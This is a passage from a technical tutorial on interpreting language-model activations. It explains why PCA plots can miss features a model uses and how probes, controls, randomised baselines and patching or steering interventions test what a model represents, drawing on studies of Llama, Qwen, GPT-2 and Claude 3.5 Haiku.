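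In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) produced a plot that showed no visible structure for a feature they knew the network computed. They trained small networks with four hidden layers on lists of random zeros and ones. Each network had two outputs. One gave an easy feature, the value of a single input. The other gave a hard feature, the sum of four other inputs modulo 2 (1 if the sum is odd, 0 if it is even). The remaining inputs were noise. By the end of training, the networks computed both features perfectly on lists they had not trained on.

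The researchers then recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the outputs. To measure how strongly these activations represent a feature, they used a reverse probe, as in the oscillator study. Let $\phi(I_i)$ be the centred activation for input $I_i$, $f(I_i)$ the feature's value and $W$ the best linear prediction. The variance explained by the feature is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W f(I_i) - \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i)\rVert^2} .$$

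They fitted $W$ on one set of inputs and computed $R_f^2$ on another. For a yes/no feature, $R_f^2$ is essentially the tag's share in the analysis of variance described earlier, computed on new data.

In *Representation biases*, a later paper addressed to neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. On the first two components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and each cluster mixed both values of the hard feature. The hard feature appeared on the third component (PC3). When the network also had to report two, three or four easy features, the hard feature moved to PC4, PC5 and PC6 respectively.

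t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together, showed the hard feature more clearly than PCA when there was one easy feature. With four easy features, the hard feature would have been difficult to see in the t-SNE plot without the labels.

The network's outputs also show this problem. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of the activations and ran the rest of the network on them, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Removing the top components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature first.

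An intervention confirmed that the network uses the 5%. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the activations predicted for its two values and added multiples of this difference to the activations. This could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing any answer for the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the activations for its two values are closer together.

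### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The easy feature explains more variance partly because the network learns it first. The network learns it almost at once, and the variance it explains keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

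The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can work out whether a sum is odd through various intermediate steps, which leave traces in the activations that don't correspond to the final answer. To include these traces, the researchers predicted the activations from all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs instead of from the odd/even answer alone. This closed the gap when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases put the hard feature slightly ahead, but it did not close the gap when the network learned both features together.

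Features present in only 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some of this difference follows from the formula for the variance due to a two-way split, $q(1-q)D^2$, which also applied to the uneven mix of formats. At the same distance $D$, a feature present in 10% of inputs has only 36% of the variance of one present in 50%.

The preference for easy features has several exceptions. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, slightly reversed this preference when used at moderate rates with Adam and similar optimisers, but only after training had fully converged. Image networks with residual connections (ResNets) represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned shape last. When other objects were added to the image, they represented colour more strongly.

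A more important exception for complexity tags came from transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. In the encoder, the part that processes the string, maximum nesting depth explained more variance than any other feature, even after the researchers controlled for length. Just before the output, the most variance was explained by the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket. A tag that is prominent on a plot of one part of a model could therefore be invisible on a plot of another.

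All these networks were small and learned artificial tasks with a separate output for each feature. A language model has no separate output for the law or complexity of a text, so the 50% and 5% figures do not apply to it. The experiments do show that a network can compute a feature perfectly and use it while the first two components show no sign of it.

### How much analysis of representations can achieve

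Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits what researchers can learn from activations but doesn't make the effort pointless. The strong features do affect the network's behaviour, so a researcher who finds them has learned something true. The conclusion that nothing else matters is doubtful. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect and neglects the others.

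A better measure of similarity may not solve this, since cosine similarity gave much the same biased picture in their experiments. Ignoring variance altogether would also mislead, because a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, and the rest of that layer's activity doesn't affect its behaviour.

Interventions are of limited help, because researchers usually choose what to change from a plot, a regression or a clustering, all of which favour large features. Changing one feature strongly may also override another that normally contributes to the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the system does and asking which parts of its behaviour the known features explain. In the toy network, this would quickly show that changing the easy feature leaves half of the outputs unaffected. A language model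 does too many things for anyone to describe completely, so the advice is easier to follow for a single ability, such as choosing the right formula.

### Null plots in language models

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) report overlapping activations of this kind in *Fresh in memory*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another, and replaced each name with a made-up alias so the model could not rely on what it already knew. They then asked the model about the aliases, recorded the activations and tagged them by training stage.

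In plots of the individual activations, the stages overlapped substantially. Yet a linear probe identified whether people it had not trained on came from the first or the last stage with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance, 50%, when the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model without the extra training, or mixed all six sets together from the start.

The result also depended on the layer and token position. The signal was strongest in the second half of the layers, at the end of the alias and at the last token. The probe detected no signal at the alias's first tokens, because the model had not yet received enough of the name to identify the person. A plot without visible structure from one of those tokens would be accurate for that position but would not be evidence about the rest of the model.

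The six centroids, by contrast, lay in training order on a nearly straight line. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues had used the tags to choose the plot's horizontal axis, which was the average difference between the first and last centroids, so the plot was not ordinary PCA.

The directions along which activations vary most may have little to do with a model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, yet removing the variation along both did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Keeping only the first 32 components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.3 to 269.

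Quemy also pushed the activations a fixed distance in different directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. They moved by 0.12 on average for the eight directions with the most variance, by 0.56 for eight random directions, and by 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. A plot of PC1 and PC2 for this layer would therefore show most of the variance but almost nothing that influences the next word.

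*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports the same concentration after GPT-2's third block and proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. PCA measures only the variance. Not every model or layer has a dominant direction. In Quemy's measurements, Pythia-70m had none, and the Qwen models had one in the middle layer but not in the final one.

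### How many texts PCA needs

A null plot can also result from having too few texts to make the tag visible. Statisticians study this with the spiked covariance model, which treats each activation as a signal along one direction plus noise. *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) states the key assumption that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction.

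Let the noise have variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, let the signal have variance $\theta$ along its own direction, and let $n$ be the number of texts. PCA finds the direction only if

$$\theta > \sqrt{d/n} .$$

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, calls this the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The threshold exists because PCA picks, from all $d$ dimensions, the direction in which these particular texts vary most. With $n = 720$ texts in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction already produces a first component with a measured variance of about $(1 + \sqrt{d/n})^2 = 11.5$, so a weak signal cannot stand out.

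Even above the threshold, PCA finds the direction only approximately. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the one PCA finds. With $\gamma = d/n$, it is

$$\frac{1 - \gamma/\theta^2}{1 + \gamma/\theta} .$$

The value is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The threshold for the 720 texts is $\sqrt{4096/720} = 2.39$. The table shows the results of applying the formula separately to each part of the invented data, and to a second version in which the laws lie at distance 3 from their common centre instead of 5.

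| Signal | True signal variance per direction | Total variance measured by PCA | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 33.3 | 40.2 | 0.85 |
| Complexity | 24 | 30.9 | 0.80 |
| Law, at distance 5 | 5 | 12.8 | 0.36 |
| Law, at distance 3 | 1.8 | up to 11.5, like pure noise | 0 |

PCA approximately recovers the laws at distance 5 but fails to recover those at distance 3. Even at distance 3, any two law centroids are 4.6 noise standard deviations apart, so someone who knew the direction between them could tell the two laws' texts apart 99% of the time.

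A researcher with only these 720 texts can still tell the laws apart fairly well by using the tags. For two laws at distance 3, assigning each new text to the nearer law centroid is right about 87% of the time. The centroids are still noisy, which explains the drop from 99%, but the tags identify which texts to average, and PCA doesn't use them.

Another method that ignores the tags is unlikely to do much better. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), below the threshold no method can usefully estimate a direction that lacks special structure, such as mostly zero coordinates. That result assumes a signal with a bell-shaped distribution, but the laws form six separate groups, so it may not apply exactly.

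Adding texts lowers the threshold, and dropping them raises it. The laws at distance 3 would pass it at about 1,265 texts, but the squared cosine would not reach 0.5 until about 4,800. The first section suggested that running PCA on the 180 prose texts alone would move the laws up to PC2 through PC6, which is correct for unlimited prose. With only 180 texts, the threshold is 4.77. The laws at distance 5 barely pass it, with a squared cosine of 0.02, so the plot would show almost nothing of them. A researcher who removes a dominant format should therefore replace the lost texts with new ones.

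The threshold is exact only when $n$ and $d$ are both very large. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that for fixed $n$ and $d$, the probability of losing the direction increases gradually, with no sharp cut-off.

Assuming isotropic noise is a bigger simplification. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 93.3% of the variance and PC2 only 0.74%. To reach the second axis of such a plot, a tag would need about 11% of the variance outside PC1. The 2.39 figure therefore cannot serve as a rule for real activations, where a tag competes mainly with other features and only partly with random noise.

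### Word length as a distractor

A search can miss structure that is there when a feature other than the labeled one obscures it. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for analogies in Gemma-2-2b. If the model represents "capital of" as a fixed shift, the step from Austria to Vienna should equal the step from Switzerland to Bern, and the four points should form a parallelogram. They computed the differences between all pairs of points and looked for clusters of similar differences.

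"The Geometry of Concepts: Sparse Autoencoder Feature Structure" first examined the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and "found mostly noise". To find out why, it examined the model's early-layer activations for pairs of related words. The first principal component of the differences between the paired activations mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens.

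Suppose one axis of an activation records a word's length in letters, and the value on a second axis is 2 higher for capitals than for countries. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, so the arrow from Austria to Vienna is (−1, 2). Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so the arrow from Switzerland to Bern is (−7, 2). The two arrows point 47 degrees apart, although both rise by 2 on the second axis, and they would coincide if the length axis were removed.

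Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions where groups differ a lot compared with the variation within each group. The clusters became much tighter, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became visible. They showed this on the activations, so it explains the failed search in the autoencoder's dictionary only by analogy. They could not interpret every distractor they found.

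Unlike PCA, linear discriminant analysis uses the group labels, so its clusters need to be confirmed on word pairs that were not used to fit the directions. Removing a single direction fitted to word length would be a milder test, because fitting it does not use the labels for the kind of analogy.

### When a null result is informative

A null result is informative if the same procedure would have detected an effect of a reasonable size. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a signal they plant and then try to recover. Quemy did this before measuring how many dimensions a language model uses. He fed two or four known variables through a fixed random network, which spread them over 64 or 512 dimensions, and his method correctly counted two and four. On a task that used only two of the four variables, it counted three, so he also learned that it could be off by one.

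A researcher can test a PCA plot's sensitivity by adding the same vector to the activations of a randomly chosen half of the texts, then repeating the analysis with shorter and shorter vectors. The shortest vector that still visibly separates the two halves gives the plot's sensitivity. The result can depend on the vector's direction, so it makes sense to try several, including a scaled-down copy of a real difference, such as the one between two formats.

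In the invented data, a planted shift of length $a$ has variance $a^2/4$, so its variance exceeds the threshold of 2.39 when $a$ is above 3.1. The table compares this result with a classifier that assigns new texts to the nearer of the two centroids.

| Planted shift, in noise standard deviations | Above the PCA threshold | Classifier's accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 90% |
| 3 | No | 78% |
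| 2 | No | 65% |
| 1 | No | 54% |
| 0.5 | No | 51% |

A shift that passes the threshold may still not appear on the first two or three axes. A shift of 4 would come after format, complexity and law, at about PC10. Even the largest shift in the table could therefore be present when a plot of the first three components shows no structure. A failed probe is much stronger evidence that a shift is absent.

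Adding a vector to recorded activations tests only the steps after recording, so it cannot show whether the researcher chose the wrong token or layer. To test those choices, the researcher has to plant the signal in the texts, for example by inserting a word into half of them, as in the banana and shed experiment. If the plot or the probe misses even that signal, its failure to find the law means little.

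A null result is also stronger when it holds across many layers, tokens and pooling methods, because the tag could have appeared in any of them. Searching this widely would weaken a positive finding.

Even a thorough null result can only set an upper limit on the size of an effect. Suppose the classifier in the table scores exactly 50% on 720 new texts. Chance alone moves this score by about 2 percentage points. A shift of 2 is therefore practically ruled out and a shift of 1 is doubtful, but a shift of 0.5 would be indistinguishable from no shift. More texts would lower the limit, but not to zero.

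The limit also applies only to the kinds of encoding the method can detect. A linear probe may miss a combination such as the odd/even sum, and a more flexible probe may miss something more complicated. Quemy similarly notes that when one of his compressed descriptions fails to preserve a model's predictions, the description may be too weak.

Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. It allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate results are unreadable without the key, but the final result decrypts to the correct answer. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why learned representations tend to be simpler. But it shows that a system can compute with information that no ordinary analysis would find in its internal states.

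A model's behaviour can show that its activations encode the law, but cannot rule it out. If the model names the right law for new problems far more often than chance, and wording and format cannot explain its success, then the activations that produce the answer must encode the law in some form, even if plots and probes have failed to find it.

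## From visible geometry to what the model represents and uses

When complexity levels line up on a plot, researchers often write that the model represents complexity. That sentence can mean three different things.

| Sense | What has to be true | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Activations differ systematically with the tag | A plot or a gap between centroids |
| Recoverability | A probe can predict the tag from the activations of new texts | A score on held-out texts |
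| Use | The output depends on the activations because they carry the tag | An intervention whose effect the researcher predicted |

Activations often vary with a text's tag, since texts with different tags usually contain different tokens. Recovering the tag from the activations is harder, and success does not imply that the model uses that information. In the section on complexity, for example, a probe could read a problem's difficulty from activations, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no special effect.

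A model can need certain activations without using them as information about the text. LLaMA2-7B, for example, needs its massive activations, but it performs just as well when they are replaced by their averages.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a similar gap. Methods that analyse activations in isolation seem likely to find "features of the activations", which explain the activations' statistics, and may miss the "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations. PCA is such a method because it uses only the activations and no information about the layers that process them.

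### Why a matching structure is not enough

Philosophers ask a related question about brains, namely what makes an internal state a representation of something outside. A popular answer relies on structural correspondence. Suppose that we can pair each internal state with an external thing, using a mapping $f$, so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things:

$$R(a,b) \;\Rightarrow\; S\big(f(a), f(b)\big) .$$

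For the arc of years, $a$ and $b$ are activations, $R$ is "further along the arc" and $S$ is "later in time". $R$ and $S$ can be quite different kinds of relation, as they are here.

Such correspondences are easy to find. If five complexity levels have different positions on PC1, we can match their order along the axis to the order of any five planets by mass, but the activations do not represent planets. Williams (2025) therefore argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions.

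Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relation. If neurons differed in colour, their hues might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain reacts to those hues. For language models, Williams cites an experiment in which researchers extracted the vector that a model added when it answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same vector when the model would have answered "China" could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only partial evidence that the model uses such vectors.

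Success relevance means that the system's success at its task depends on how closely the two structures match. Distances in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids by luck, but this would not help the frog catch flies. Place cells in a rat's brain are more likely to meet the condition. Each is most active at a particular location, and the connections between them mirror which locations are adjacent. This match may help the rat find short routes.

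Text-only models are also difficult to interpret because the statistics of text themselves reflect the world. A model whose activations match the similarities among colours may only be using patterns in how people use colour words. The same doubt applies to the circle of months, which follows from word counts.

Williams thinks that whether a model represents real things or only text depends partly on its task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had written about it yet, "Warsaw" would be a wrong answer about Poland but still a good prediction of what people write. Initial training rewards only the prediction. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers, which gives the model a task that involves the world. He concludes that text-based models may represent real things, and that whether they do is an empirical question. By the same reasoning, two models with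 identical plots for Hooke's law could differ in whether they represent springs or only texts about springs.

### From a plot to use in four premises

A researcher who moves from an ordered plot to the claim that the model uses the tag relies on four premises:

1. The activations follow the order of the tag.
2. No surface variable, such as length or a particular word, explains the order.
3. The order does not simply come from the input or from the architecture of an untrained network.
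4. Changing the activations along the order changes the output as the tag predicts.

The order may be a coincidence, or it may hold for centroids but not for single texts. The section on orderings describes how to check for these problems with permutation tests and by projecting new texts onto the original axes.

Surface variables are harder to exclude, because researchers can match texts only on the variables they think of. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, help show what a probe could achieve without the tag. The researcher gives each word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it predicts bracket depth for 95% of unseen tokens and the random labels for 90%, memorising could account for most of its success. Shuffling the labels separately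 for every text is an easier test to pass, because it also removes the link between words and labels.

Another control is to train a probe on activations that cannot contain the answer. In a prompt that asks for the larger of two numbers, the causal mask prevents the activation at the first number from depending on the second. A probe trained on that activation to predict the second number should do no better than chance, unless the researcher chose the numbers in a way that makes the first predictive of the second, for example by never letting both start with the same digit. This probe's score is the baseline for probes elsewhere in the prompt.

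#### Untrained networks

The third premise needs a comparison with an untrained model. A random linear map into many dimensions roughly preserves relative distances, so if prose and code already form separate clusters in the token vectors, random layers may well keep them separate. Clustering by format in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the layers learned anything.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show that an untrained network can look convincingly interpretable. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 dictionary directions from each autoencoder. A language model described when each direction was active, then used the description to judge which tokens had activated it. A direction counted as more interpretable when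 these judgements were more accurate.

They repeated this on three randomised versions of each model. The first was the model before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third also had new random weights but kept the trained token vectors. In many settings the randomised models scored about as well as the trained one, especially among the larger models. Another control gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. So the high scores required consistent token vectors but not trained layers.

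The trained models' dictionary directions responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those of the randomised models mostly continued to respond to one or a few. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.

This control is just as easy to run for PCA plots, which the study did not use. The researcher passes the same texts through a randomised copy of the model and repeats the analysis. To see how much the trained token vectors contribute to a pattern, the researcher can keep them in one copy and randomise them in another. A pattern that appears in every copy is not evidence of learning, although the trained model may still use it. For example, token identity survives random layers, and a trained model certainly uses it.

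#### Interventions

The fourth premise requires changing activations while the model runs. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source text and copies some of its activations into a run on a target text. To copy only the part along one direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1, the target's activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = x + u\,\big(u^{\top}x_{\text{source}} - u^{\top}x\big) .$$

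If the coordinate along $u$ is 5 in the source run and 2 in the target run, the patch adds 3 along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. Steering instead adds a chosen vector without a matching source run.

The researcher should choose prompts for which different explanations predict different answers. For a law tag, the source prompt could ask by what factor a spring's stored energy grows when its stretch triples. Energy grows with the square of the stretch, so the answer is 9. The target prompt could ask by what factor the force grows when the stretch doubles, where the answer is 2. The researcher then patches the candidate law direction from source to target.

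| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 2 | The patch had no effect |
| 3 | It carried the factor by which the stretch grew |
| 4 | It carried the quadratic law |
| 9 | It carried the finished answer |

Only an answer of 4 supports the claim that the direction encodes the law. If the source had also used a factor of two, we would expect an answer of 4 whether the direction encoded the law or the source's final answer.

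An intervention that has the predicted effect is still open to objections. A large change to the activations may disrupt the model in general, so the researcher should compare it with equally large changes in random directions. A direction found by optimisation may work only on the examples used to find it. If patching a direction changes the answer, this shows that the direction is sufficient to change it, but not that the model needs it, because other parts of the model may do the same job when it is missing.

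### A curve that the model computes with

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), investigates how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Many documents have lines of limited width, so to predict them well, a model has to judge whether the next word fits, but it receives only tokens, with no character counts. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku reliably predicted the line breaks by the third line.

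Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 2 for each of 150 counts of the characters so far in the line. When they applied PCA, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six components were needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the count lies along a straight line. As with the arc of years, a probe can find a direction along which the count rises steadily even when the averages form a curve.

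Two interventions tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing the space of the leading components from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing a random space of the same dimension served as the comparison. The other intervention changed the count itself. At the end of a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

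$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, and it was enough to make the change within the six dimensions.

The curvature helps certain attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by a dot product, so if both quantities lay along a single straight line, the score would essentially be the count times the width. A count of 45 would score 2,250 in a line of width 50 and 4,500 in a line of width 100, although the second line has far more room left. No threshold on this score could identify the end of a line.

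On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity relative to the other. In a simplified version with a circle, count $i$ lies at angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. If the head rotates the counts forward by $\epsilon$ characters, the score is

$$\cos\big(\theta(i + \epsilon - k)\big) ,$$

which is highest when the line has exactly $\epsilon$ characters left, whatever its width. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters, but their combined output separates the values.

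A curve also makes it easier to keep 150 counts apart. If the counts lay along a single line, separating them well would require some very long vectors, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length.

The character count comes partly from a surface variable, the number of tokens since the last line break. Heads in the first layer assume about four characters per token and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Token count is therefore part of the mechanism, and its correlation with the curve is not a reason to dismiss the curve. A surface variable undermines a claim of representation only if it explains the pattern without the tag, and here the correction for token length makes the estimate of characters more accurate than one based on token count alone.

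The mechanism also predicted an error on new text. Some of the counting heads restart the count at "@@", which marks sections in files that list code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Because this test changes the text and not the activations, it avoids the objection that editing activations may push the model into an unnatural state.

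This case meets Williams's conditions unusually well. Later layers respond to positions on the curve, and good line breaking depends on how accurately those positions match the count. The doubt about text-only models, which would remain for a law of springs, does not apply here because the count is a fact about the text.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they had not separated the current count from the line width. They learned which quantity to use as the tag from an unsupervised dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's. They needed to know this before they could average the activations by that quantity and see the curve with PCA.

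### A curve beside the direction that matters

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, reached a different result for number comparison. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, which it always gets right. At layer 13 of 28, the activations at the first number form a curve on PC1 and PC3. Interventions showed that a single straight direction is enough for the comparison, although the plot might suggest that the model moves along the curve.

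The design separates the position of the larger number from its value. In one example, the source prompt contains 99 and 61, and the target prompt contains 12 and 61. Without a patch, the model answers the target prompt with 61. If a patch from the source carries "the first number is larger", the model should answer 12, the first number in the target prompt. If the patch carries the value, the model should answer 99. The model answered 12, so the patch carried the position of the larger number.

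Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Hindupur and colleagues measured it on 400 prompts, both for the first digit of the answer and for the whole number. They obtained the learned directions by running distributed alignment search on 128 separate prompts. This method adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the predicted answers.

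| Patched part | Number that differs between prompts | First digit correct | Whole number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, first number: full activation | First | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13, first number: learned direction | First | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Layer 13, second number: full activation | Second | 98.0% | 11.5% |
| Layer 13, second number: PC1 | Second | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Layer 14, second number: plane for both numbers | First | 81.0% | 81.0% |
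| Layer 14, second number: plane for both numbers | Second | 94.8% | 94.0% |

PC1 can be a poor guide at one token and a good one a few tokens later, even in the same model and at the same layer. At the first number, it had too little causal effect, so the researchers had to search for another direction, which succeeded 94% of the time. At the second number, PC1 itself succeeded 79% of the time. It was a better choice there than a learned direction, which partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the number.

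Replacing the full activation does not necessarily work better than replacing only PC1. Replacing the full activation at the second number nearly always produced the right first digit but rarely the right number. In one case, the target prompt contained 55 and 33, the source contained 55 and 70, and the model output 30, because the full patch had also copied the last digit of 70. Patching only PC1 mostly avoided this mixture because PC1 encoded the number's size without its last digit.

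Hindupur and colleagues also traced the steps that follow. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position, where the two occupy nearly perpendicular directions. In the plane they span, a straight line separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is. Some neurons in that layer's MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine these comparisons into an answer for the whole range. Freezing twelve of the neurons greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

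This account of the neurons makes it less likely that the learned direction is a shortcut created by the search. Overfitting is a risk, since a direction fitted to 16 prompts was right on all of them but on only 69% of held-out prompts. The researchers repeated the search for the first number's direction from another starting point and found almost the same direction.

They claim only that patching the directions is sufficient, not that the model needs them. The test prompts are also fairly easy, because the numbers in each one are at least ten apart. They don't test whether a single direction also decides between close numbers such as 46 and 47, where the curve might matter more.

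The different operations help explain why the two studies reach different conclusions about curves. Haiku's attention heads must detect when a difference falls within a narrow window, which a dot product of two straight-line codes cannot do. Qwen's head only copies a number, and the neurons that follow make the comparison. Haiku's last step resembles Qwen's plane. The model represents the characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular spaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. This step needs very little curvature, although Haiku's attention heads use strong curvature.

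### The same function with an elephant inside

In both studies, the researchers took the geometry as they found it and asked what the model did with it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how far the function of a network determines its geometry in the first place. They analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. An input $x$ gives the hidden activation $h = W_1x$ and the output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

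$$\big(W_2Q^{-1}\big)\big(QW_1\big)x = W_2W_1x .$$

The output is the same for every input, but the hidden activation has changed from $h$ to $Qh$. If $Q$ only rotates the space, all distances and the PCA plot stay the same. If $Q$ stretches some directions, the plot can change completely.

If four texts have hidden activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), where the first number encodes law and the second encodes format, the variances are 4 and 1, so PC1 shows law. Multiplying the second number by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the output exactly the same, but the variances become 4 and 100, so PC1 shows format.

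The freedom goes much further than swapping two components. Braun and colleagues trained such networks to place items in a hierarchy, like a family tree of concepts. They could choose weights that solve the task perfectly and also arrange the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, although the task contains nothing like an elephant and the shape can't be detected from the output. They also show that networks with the same hidden activations can compute different functions, because their output weights may differ.

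Several constraints reduce this freedom. One minimizes the total of squared activations and squared output weights, and another minimizes the squared weights in both layers. Under either constraint, the hidden geometry is unique apart from rotations and reflections, so the similarities between items depend only on the training data. These similarities follow the hierarchy alone under the first constraint, but also reflect similarities among the inputs under the second.

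Robustness to noise in the weights has the same effect as the constraint on activations and output weights. Errors in the output weights do more damage when the activations they multiply are large, and errors in the input weights do more damage when the output weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 ,$$

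plus a constant, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. In the example with four texts and two output weights of 1, this sum is 20 + 2 = 22. After the stretch it is about 417, so the version dominated by format is far more fragile. Good performance on new data does not remove the freedom, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. A network can therefore generalise well and still have an arbitrary geometry.

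Something similar is possible in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 images, arranged as a grid, resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's classification of any training image.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces shapes unrelated to the task, such as the elephant. The digit network began with small weights, and its geometry reflected the digit classes before it was altered. Training often favours small weights, which may explain why real plots so often match the task. Language models also normalise their activations between layers, so stretching the residual stream would usually change the output. But each attention head applies two matrices in a row with no nonlinear step between them, and the equation above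 applies exactly to activations recorded between those matrices.

The elephant example shows that neither function nor geometry can be deduced from the other by logic alone. A researcher who infers one from the other is assuming something about training, and can check the result for a particular model with an intervention.

### Steering along the curve

Defenders of geometric analysis can reply that geometry helps predict which interventions will work. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested this with Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, its predicted probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that produced the list. The researchers call the model's internal estimate of this distribution a belief.

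When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and held the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve on a PCA plot. Varying the standard deviation traced another curve at right angles to it. Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 without changing the standard deviation. The usual method takes the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 and adds half of it:

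$$x' = x + \tfrac12\big(\bar{x}_{700} - \bar{x}_{300}\big) .$$

This steering follows the straight line between the two ends, but the activations for 500 lie on the bend. The mean of the predicted distribution reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide. Steering along a smooth curve through the intermediate centroids kept the distribution much closer to the target.

The probe results also suggested curvature. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 did progressively worse on pairs further along the curve. A classifier with a separate direction for each mean was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. A single direction therefore worked poorly across the whole range, even though neighbouring means were easy to tell apart. Sarfati and colleagues stress that these directions show how to read the mean from the activations, not where the activations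 lie.

The wide distribution may be a natural state for the model. When the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became wider for about 300 tokens. The straight-line patch might produce similar uncertainty, though it would still fail if the goal were to change only the mean.

The comparison with Qwen suggests that whether a curved path is needed depends partly on what the researcher measures. When a model chooses the larger of two numbers, an error in the activation matters only if it changes the choice. A predicted distribution has a mean and a width, and the straight path changed both. If Sarfati and colleagues had measured only the mean, the straight path would have looked successful.

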